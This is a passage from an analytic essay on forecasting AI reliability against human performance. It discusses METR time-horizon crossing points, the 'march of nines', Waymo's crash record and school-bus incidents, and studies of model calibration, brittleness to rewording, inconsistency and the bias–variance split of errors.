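Most of this difference follows from the formula and requires no extra progress. Suppose new models keep GPT-5's slope and only the intercept improves. Raising α by 0.58 doubles the 50% horizon. The same increase adds 0.58/0.19, or about 3, to the exponent in the crossing formula, which makes the crossing about eight times longer. A 50% horizon that doubles every 6.8 months then implies a crossing that doubles every 2.2 months, close to the 1.9 the blogger found. The two lines are nearly parallel, so a small upward shift in one moves their crossing a long way.

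With a fixed slope, however, the crossing never becomes infinite. It grows exponentially, and there is always some length beyond which people do better. To get a date for passing people at every length, the blogger needed the AI slope to be approaching the human one, and fitted a hyperbola:

$$H_h(t) = \frac{A}{(t_c - t)^m}$$

Here *t* is the date, *A* and *m* set the shape, and $t_c$ is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. Using the 22% success rate fitted for METR's contractors on 16-hour tasks, the blogger got a $t_c$ of 2 September 2026. The contractors had weak incentives, so the blogger also tried higher human success rates at 16 hours. A rate of 50% moved the date to 28 December 2026, and 80% moved it to 16 April 2027.

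The statistical support for a hyperbola is weak. The blogger compared it with an exponential using the Akaike criterion, which favours curves that fit the data well with few parameters. The hyperbola got 99% of the weight when fitted to the crossing point, but 45% when fitted to METR's 50% horizon. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose measurements involved various workarounds, and the blogger warned that the result was quite sensitive to which models were included. A straight line through the slopes themselves gave a much later date for reaching the human slope, around 2029. The slopes improved so erratically that time explained only about 30% of their variation, even among OpenAI's models alone.

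Other analyses of METR's data also suggest caution about any precise date. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four reasonable models that fit METR's results about equally well but produce very different forecasts. The AI Futures timelines model includes a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. METR pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

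### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 444-billion-minute horizon

METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 just as the blogger was finishing the analysis. The previous leader, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a crossing point of 440 minutes. In an addendum, the blogger calculated that Opus 4.5's was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

The blogger warned against taking the number literally, but saw it as support for a curve that rises to infinity. The number is better evidence that the measure is unstable. Opus 4.5's slope was −0.40 and the human slope was −0.38. With the intercepts about 0.7 apart, a difference of 0.02 between the slopes gives an exponent in the high thirties. The crossing would have been at about 32 years if the difference had been 0.03, and at about 15 days if it had been 0.05. METR's data are too imprecise to distinguish such small differences. Its 95% confidence interval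 for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

An AI can also get a flatter slope by doing worse on easy tasks. Opus 4.5's intercept was slightly lower than those of earlier models, so part of its apparent advantage on long tasks came from a curve that started lower and fell more gently. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered results describe a strictly better AI, but the fitted curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. By a rough calculation from these figures, the crossing point would fall much further, from an astronomical length to around 100 hours. A measure that falls so far when an AI fixes its mistakes on easy tasks isn't suitable for forecasting.

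The March analysis gives two further reasons to distrust the slopes. Until 3 March 2026, an error in METR's fitting procedure made every AI's curve slightly too shallow. METR also found that curves with the same slope for all AI systems best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, so differences in slope between models seem to be mostly noise. This leaves little support for the claim that AI slopes are steadily approaching the human one, and the projected dates depend on that claim.

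The choice of human baseline matters even more. If people succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks rather than 22%, Opus 4.5's crossing point drops from 444 billion minutes to 36. But the projected date for passing people at every task length moves by only four months, mainly because the blogger chose a hyperbola, which rises so steeply near its end that even a large change in the starting point barely affects the date.

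### The forecasts in late 2026

By early December 2026, the first projected date had passed and the second was three weeks away. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The models' 50% horizons reach 27 hours, where the old human curve predicts a success rate of about 17%. The September forecast was about right for the kind of work METR measures, when models are compared with contractors paid as METR paid them.

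Comparing the models with better-motivated people is harder. One rough way is to assume an agent with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope, then find where its curve would cross each of the blogger's three human curves.

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Crossing point of Claude Opus 4.5 | Crossing point of an agent with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 444 billion minutes | Several thousand hours |
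| 50% | 36 minutes | About 41 hours |
| 80% | About 6 minutes | About 4 hours |

The first row appears to show AI getting worse only because GPT-5's slope is steeper than Opus 4.5's. In the other two rows, the task length at which the curves cross has grown by a factor of 40 or more. If good professionals complete half of all 16-hour tasks, the best public models would now be more reliable than they are on tasks of up to a working week. If professionals complete 80%, they would still do better than the models on any task longer than half a working day. These estimates are approximate because they combine a human curve from 2025 with an AI horizon from a newer and harder set of tasks. But they show that the missing information is about how people perform on long tasks. METR could learn more about when AI will pass professionals by paying a few dozen of them properly to finish such tasks than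 by refining its curves for AI.

The forecast is weaker as a claim about work in general. Newsroom America reported that in one of METR's November tests of judgment, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model can therefore beat the human curve at every task length METR has measured and still do worse than people on work that METR's original tasks left out.

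The comparison is also doubtful for very short tasks, where AI's lead seems most secure. METR's human curve implies that professionals fail 7% of one-minute tasks, while GPT-5's curve implies a failure rate of 1.6%. But the human curve is fitted mostly to much longer tasks. Research on human reliability cited in METR's March analysis suggests that people fail trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1% of the time. By that standard, GPT-5 makes roughly two to three times as many errors as a person on the simplest tasks.

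## The view that AI must match people's rarest failures, and the record of self-driving cars

An error rate of 0.5% on trivial tasks, which is good in an office, would be disastrous on a road. In some jobs people fail so rarely that no AI benchmark could measure a rate that low, and on one view AI has to match people's reliability in those jobs. Alyssa Vance argued for this view in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) by asking why self-driving cars had taken so long. Google's project began four years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, yet 13 years later it was still not in large-scale use.

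Vance's explanation was that benchmarks measure average performance, while driving and many other jobs require AI to match humans' worst-case performance. The best models score about 99.9% on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. Higher accuracy is impractical to measure because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous.

### Estimating the human worst case

The US has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, then one decision in 10 billion is fatal:

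$$\frac{1\ \text{death}}{10^8\ \text{miles}} \times \frac{1\ \text{mile}}{10^2\ \text{decisions}} = \frac{1\ \text{death}}{10^{10}\ \text{decisions}}$$

Vance compared human drivers with text-generating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation working on worst-case performance. The models failed about 3 times in 100,000. By this count, the drivers were about 300,000 times as reliable, a gap of five and a half nines. Vance made similar estimates for other jobs.

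| Job | How often disaster happens | Assumed chances to fail | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Serving at McDonald's without racial abuse | About 10 incidents a year, with 70 million customers a day | 1 per customer | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Flying an airliner | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | 1 in 1 billion |
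| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |

### The march of nines

A forecaster needs a rate of progress to turn such a gap into a date. Vance suggested that each additional nine typically takes the same amount of engineering effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called this rule a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He estimated that a working demonstration has only the first nine, and that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. In about 2014, he had thought the technology was very close after a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a car from Google's self-driving project, now Alphabet's Waymo.

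If each added nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of work, the failure rate falls exponentially with effort. The constant-hazard model has the same form, and at the current pace AI agents gain a nine about every 12 months. Karpathy's figures imply 20 to 30 months per nine for driving. At that driving pace, AI starting from Vance's gap in 2022 would reach the human standard between 2031 and 2036.

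The rule rests on engineers' impressions of a few products, and Karpathy wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. He expects the rule to apply to software that handles sensitive data, where one mistake can expose millions of people's records, but not to casual programming. How many nines a job needs depends on how much harm an uncaught error would do. Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so putting AI into a new job might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy granted part of this but doubted that current models generalise that well.

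### Which objections weaken the estimate

Readers of Vance's post disputed that drivers make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. They replied that drivers make many more decisions than that but correct most of the bad ones with later decisions. One reader recalled that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it.

This objection invalidates the per-decision figure. The 100 decisions per mile was a guess, and if the true number were 10, the failure rate would become one in a billion without anyone driving differently. The comparison with Redwood's models also fails, because Redwood counted every bad output as a failure, while a road death usually takes a series of uncorrected errors. The human record of one death per 100 million miles still stands, because it measures outcomes. But the gap of five and a half nines and the dates derived from it have no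 sound basis.

Drivers also differ from digit classifiers in that they can slow down when they see something puzzling ahead. One reader thought existing models could reach six or seven nines on MNIST if they were allowed to answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another doubted this would work on harder tasks without a lot of engineering for each one.

Other readers gave much of the credit for human reliability to engineers and institutions. Surgery used to be far deadlier, and road and vehicle designers have spent a century making crashes rarer and easier to survive. This weakens the claim that people are reliable in themselves, but an AI that takes over a job still has to match what people achieve with guardrails and checklists. The AI also gets most of the same protection, because an airbag works whoever is driving. But safeguards designed for typical human mistakes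 may do little about the kinds people never make.

The average death rate of one per 100 million miles includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver does better. If anything, this raises the standard for AI. The relevant average depends on whom the AI replaces, and a robotaxi mostly replaces taxi drivers, who are probably sober. The correction is small on a scale of nines. If attentive drivers were three times as safe as the average, the target would rise by about half a nine.

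### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its public data hub, the company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo bases the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't make this correction for crashes that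 cause serious injuries or set off airbags. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and it includes impaired drivers.

On these terms, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury or with an airbag deployment than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, so with chance alone taken into account, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. The table gives the main types of injury crash. Its ranges allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

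| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
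| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The researchers also found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than people did, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and did not do significantly worse in any type of crash.

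An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% were even possibly reportable. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. That is a 68% reduction (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

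The two analyses differ widely on how often people crash. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and weights the benchmark towards busy streets. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area and instead excluded Waymo's most trivial crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by its own method and 76% by theirs. Even for driving, where governments have recorded crashes for decades, the human baseline can vary fivefold depending on the method. Waymo has a much lower crash rate than human drivers in San Francisco by both methods, but Teoh and colleagues found no advantage in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

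Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries, since about half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened with nobody on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. But airbags go off whether or not a car has passengers, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

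### A different mix of crashes

The reductions in Waymo's table range from 48% to 97%, depending on the type of crash. If automated driving were human driving with a lower error rate, every type would fall by about the same proportion. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark.

In most of these, another driver hits the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues counted 15 reportable rear-end crashes between a Waymo and one other vehicle, and the Waymo hit the other vehicle in only two. Waymos hit the car in front at a rate 91% below the human rate and were hit from behind at a rate 40% below it. The confidence interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference.

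Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can include every company that reports driverless crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, compared with 100 for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes, between a fifth and a little over half as large. The language model Jang used to classify the written accounts agreed with the official coding of crash type only 74% of the time, but correcting its known errors makes the single-vehicle result stronger. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said that Waymo's cars had never run off the road into trees, as people sometimes do.

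### School buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars have also failed in situations that a learner driver could handle. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' actions in a new way. Cars running it stopped for a bus but sometimes drove on too early, because the software had calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 related citations and no collisions. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents in a letter that NHTSA raised with the company.

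Waymo updated its whole fleet in November 2025, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes one on 12 January 2026. A Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

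People make this error too, and in the Austin case the software's first response was better than that of most drivers around it. The person whose job was to resolve the car's uncertainty caused the failure. But a single release spread the August 2025 fault to a whole fleet, whereas human drivers pass buses one at a time and for their own reasons. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

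Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars froze mid-ride across the city during a power cut on 20 December 2025, which affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. The software is designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and Waymo said in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. With so many signals out at once, the requests formed a backlog and the cars waited. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others.

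On an ordinary day, stopping to request help is a sensible way for a robotaxi to avoid crashes, much like a driver slowing down for something unfamiliar. It stops working when hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis stuck in place after an earthquake, flood or fire. Crash statistics capture almost none of this, because a car that blocks a road without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash.

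Waymo also decides where and when the cars in these statistics drive. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, and its interim remedy included tighter weather restrictions, according to NHTSA's notice. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. An operator can keep an AI's failure rate low by withdrawing it from the conditions it handles badly. Human drivers can also avoid conditions they handle badly but do so much less, and the benchmark includes whatever conditions they drove in.

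### How much evidence a rare failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently, and gets through *n* trials without failing. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

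The last step uses the approximation that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when *p* is small. Measuring a 99% time horizon would therefore take around 300 tasks, and showing 99.99% reliability would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. After one trial without a failure (*n* = 1), the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, so Karpathy's faultless ride in 2014 was compatible with a car that failed on most trips.

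To show that it has no more than one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a slightly higher death rate in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Even a fleet that is safer than people will often fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 470 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million. Milder events are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 6.1 million miles of self-driving with trained operators on board, which was enough to detect moderate-to-large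 differences in the two mildest classes of collision.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 300 million, but it should be compared with people driving on city streets, where fatal crashes are more frequent. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, people driving Waymo's distance would be in about six fatal crashes. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. The upper limit on its expected number of fatal crashes would be three, half the human figure, if none of its three or so crashes with serious injury or death were fatal, and nearly eight if all three were. The comparison with people therefore remains open on the one measure Vance used, although Waymo has much lower rates of every more common kind of harm.

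The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that the trials are independent. The miles Waymo drove before August 2025 could not reveal a fault that a new release introduced. The 7,000 dark signals on 20 December provided 7,000 trials of how a car crosses a junction, but only one of how a fleet handles a power cut. For failures shared across a fleet, *n* is the number of releases and emergencies, which may stay below ten however many miles the cars drive.

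### How the forecasts for driving fared

The optimistic forecasts were badly wrong. In August 2016, Ford said it would launch a fully autonomous car for commercial ride-hailing in 2021, but it never did. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix that year, but its cars covered only about 74,000 driverless miles there.

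Rare failures caused some of the delay, which is consistent with Vance's argument. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October.

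The pessimistic forecast also did poorly. Vance's gap and Karpathy's pace together implied that AI would match human drivers in the 2030s, but by the end of 2024 Waymo's rate of injury crashes was already about 80% below the human rate in its cities. The error came more from the unit of measurement than from the pace. On Waymo's benchmark, a human driver has an injury crash on about one ten-mile trip in 27,000, which is 4.4 nines. If a forecaster in 2014 had counted these trips instead of decisions, starting from one nine and adding another every 20 to 30 months, they would have predicted that AI would match the human rate between about 2020 and 2023. For deaths, the prediction would have been 2024 to 2029. These inputs are easier to choose in hindsight, and Tesla's pace may differ from Waymo's, but the march of nines is much more accurate when applied to whole trips.

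Matching human drivers on safety has also not been enough to replace them. In 2025, Karpathy still described self-driving as nowhere near finished, because the cars were few, expensive and dependent on remote staff. Waymo owned about 4,000 cars in late 2026, an estimate based on NHTSA's latest inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles, or nearly three quarters of the fleet.

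## The view that AI systems fail in ways people do not

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, but a single software release made cars across its fleet drive on too soon after stopping for school buses. Supporters of different-failure models expect AI to show the same pattern in other work, with a good average record and failures no competent person would produce. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders gave a well-known short statement of this view in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025). They argued that AI mistakes stand out more for their weirdness than for how often they happen or how much harm they do.

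### Checks designed for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders think human mistakes are fairly easy to anticipate. Mistakes come at the edge of what a person knows, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They become more common when people are tired or distracted. People also often know their limits, so someone bad at calculus will tend to answer "I don't know" to calculus questions.

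Many institutions depend on these regularities. Casinos rotate dealers because they make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts also catch the kinds of mistakes people are known to make.

According to Schneier and Sanders, mistakes by large language models don't cluster around particular topics, and the models express just as much confidence when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A business that asks a model for advice therefore has to check that it is reliable both on what makes a product profitable and on what money is. Nobody would think to check a human analyst on the second point, because anyone who understands profit also understands money.

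They suggested that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily. Users could also adopt checks that a person would never put up with, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers.

The essay gives examples but doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. Models have changed a great deal since it appeared, and some of the differences it describes have held up much better than others.

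### Where the mistakes fall

AI mistakes cluster on harder tasks, which contradicts at least the strong form of the claim that they are spread evenly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and every model was less accurate on the harder tasks. Human mistakes may cluster around different tasks, and only an item-by-item comparison can settle whether they do.

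The claim about fatigue is sounder, since rotating software like a casino dealer would achieve nothing.

### Whether models know when they are wrong

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer, and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions required precise arithmetic or imagining a physical scene. Others were about a particular word in a well-known book, or facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

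They graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds 0.01. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time will average 0.1875.

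Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The best models of early 2026 were therefore less confident when they were wrong, but Schneier and Sanders's description still fitted some of the cheaper ones.

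The near-tie between the best models and the volunteer slightly favors the models, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83% of the questions right and the volunteer about 70%. If each had given their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Judging each question separately cut the volunteer's score by about half, but Gemini's by only 28%. On this evidence, the volunteer was better at telling good answers from bad ones, though a single volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

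A supervisor who has to decide which work to check needs more than calibration. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure.

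Agents rated their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had not improved on GAIA and was worse in some of the newest models. It had generally improved on τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. But for most models on τ-bench, discarding the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random.

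Faulty tests can make models look more overconfident than they are. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Calibration looked much better on the 26 sound tasks, since a rightly confident agent appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

A model's stated confidence can also be informative on one kind of task and useless on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence rating was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

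### Sensitivity to wording

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, they measured how far accuracy fell from the original questions to the worst altered version. The table gives these falls in percentage points for two commercial models and one small open model.

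| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before or after the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters and added material lowered the commercial models' scores far less than the small model's, but typos still lowered them by several points. Ordinary paraphrasing made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's score, but another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions, making them easier.

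Differences in wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in whether the commercial models got a question right. That share is an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and some answers would have changed even with the same wording. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning, so newer models that reason before answering may do better. The gain from reasoning may be small, though, since the average loss from the most damaging changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4 when Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step.

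A more recent paper, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), was more reassuring. Its benchmark consists of choices about what to protect, such as whether to rescue a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. The models' behaviour was robust to paraphrases of 262 of these questions, though other kinds of rewording might still affect it.

Agents seem more vulnerable to rewording when a task can be done in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues gave them five paraphrases of each instruction. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different web search.

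Sensitivity to wording is also the least distinctive of the supposed differences. Schneier and Sanders themselves pointed out that the phrasing of an opinion poll can change people's answers drastically. None of these tests gave the reworded questions to people, so they can't show whether AI is more sensitive than people are. Typos would probably lower a careful reader's score by less than six points, but this is a guess.

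### Repeated attempts at the same task

Models can also give different results when the wording stays the same. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 operations research tasks three times each. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times. One success was therefore little reason to count on it to solve the same task again.

Stronger models can be much more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on diagnosing failures in cloud software, using 90 cases. Agents using GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier model, solved 32–36% of the cases in only one or two of three attempts. With the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7–8%. Bi and colleagues concluded that a stronger model mainly improves reliability. Their study is the best recent evidence that greater capability reduces inconsistency, though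 it covers only one kind of work.

Inconsistency can be a useful warning sign. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents the same requests several times and compared the tools they used. Agents were right 90% of the time where their choice and order of tools were most consistent, and 61% where they were least consistent. Variation in the exact inputs to the tools made no significant difference. A supervisor who can't rely on an agent to admit doubt could therefore run each task several times and look more closely at those where the tools or their order change.

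### Bias and variance

Asking again helps only if the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often they do. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the part that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is variance's share of the total. Over a set of questions *i*, it is

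$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

Suppose a model answers the same four-option question ten times, and the right answer is A. One version of the calculation treats each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Bias² is the squared distance from the right answer to the average of the ten lists, and variance is the average squared distance from the individual lists to that average. The error is the sum of the two, and if both are halved, it equals the share of wrong answers.

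| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model in the last row is the most accurate and also the most incoherent. On any single question, a rare mistake counts almost entirely as variance, because the model usually gives a different answer. A high incoherence figure therefore describes the mistakes the model still makes and doesn't mean that it makes many.

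Hägele and colleagues used a related formula, based on probabilities, for their main results, and found similar patterns with the version above. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes in AI. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

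In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although about as accurate. But telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and in most cases slightly reduced incoherence.

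The relation between incoherence and model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Averaging several o4-mini answers to the same science question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. This supports Schneier and Sanders's advice to ask a model the same question repeatedly. But because bias remains, a vote won't correct a wrong answer that every attempt gives. Averaging also can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer.

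### The dispute over incoherence

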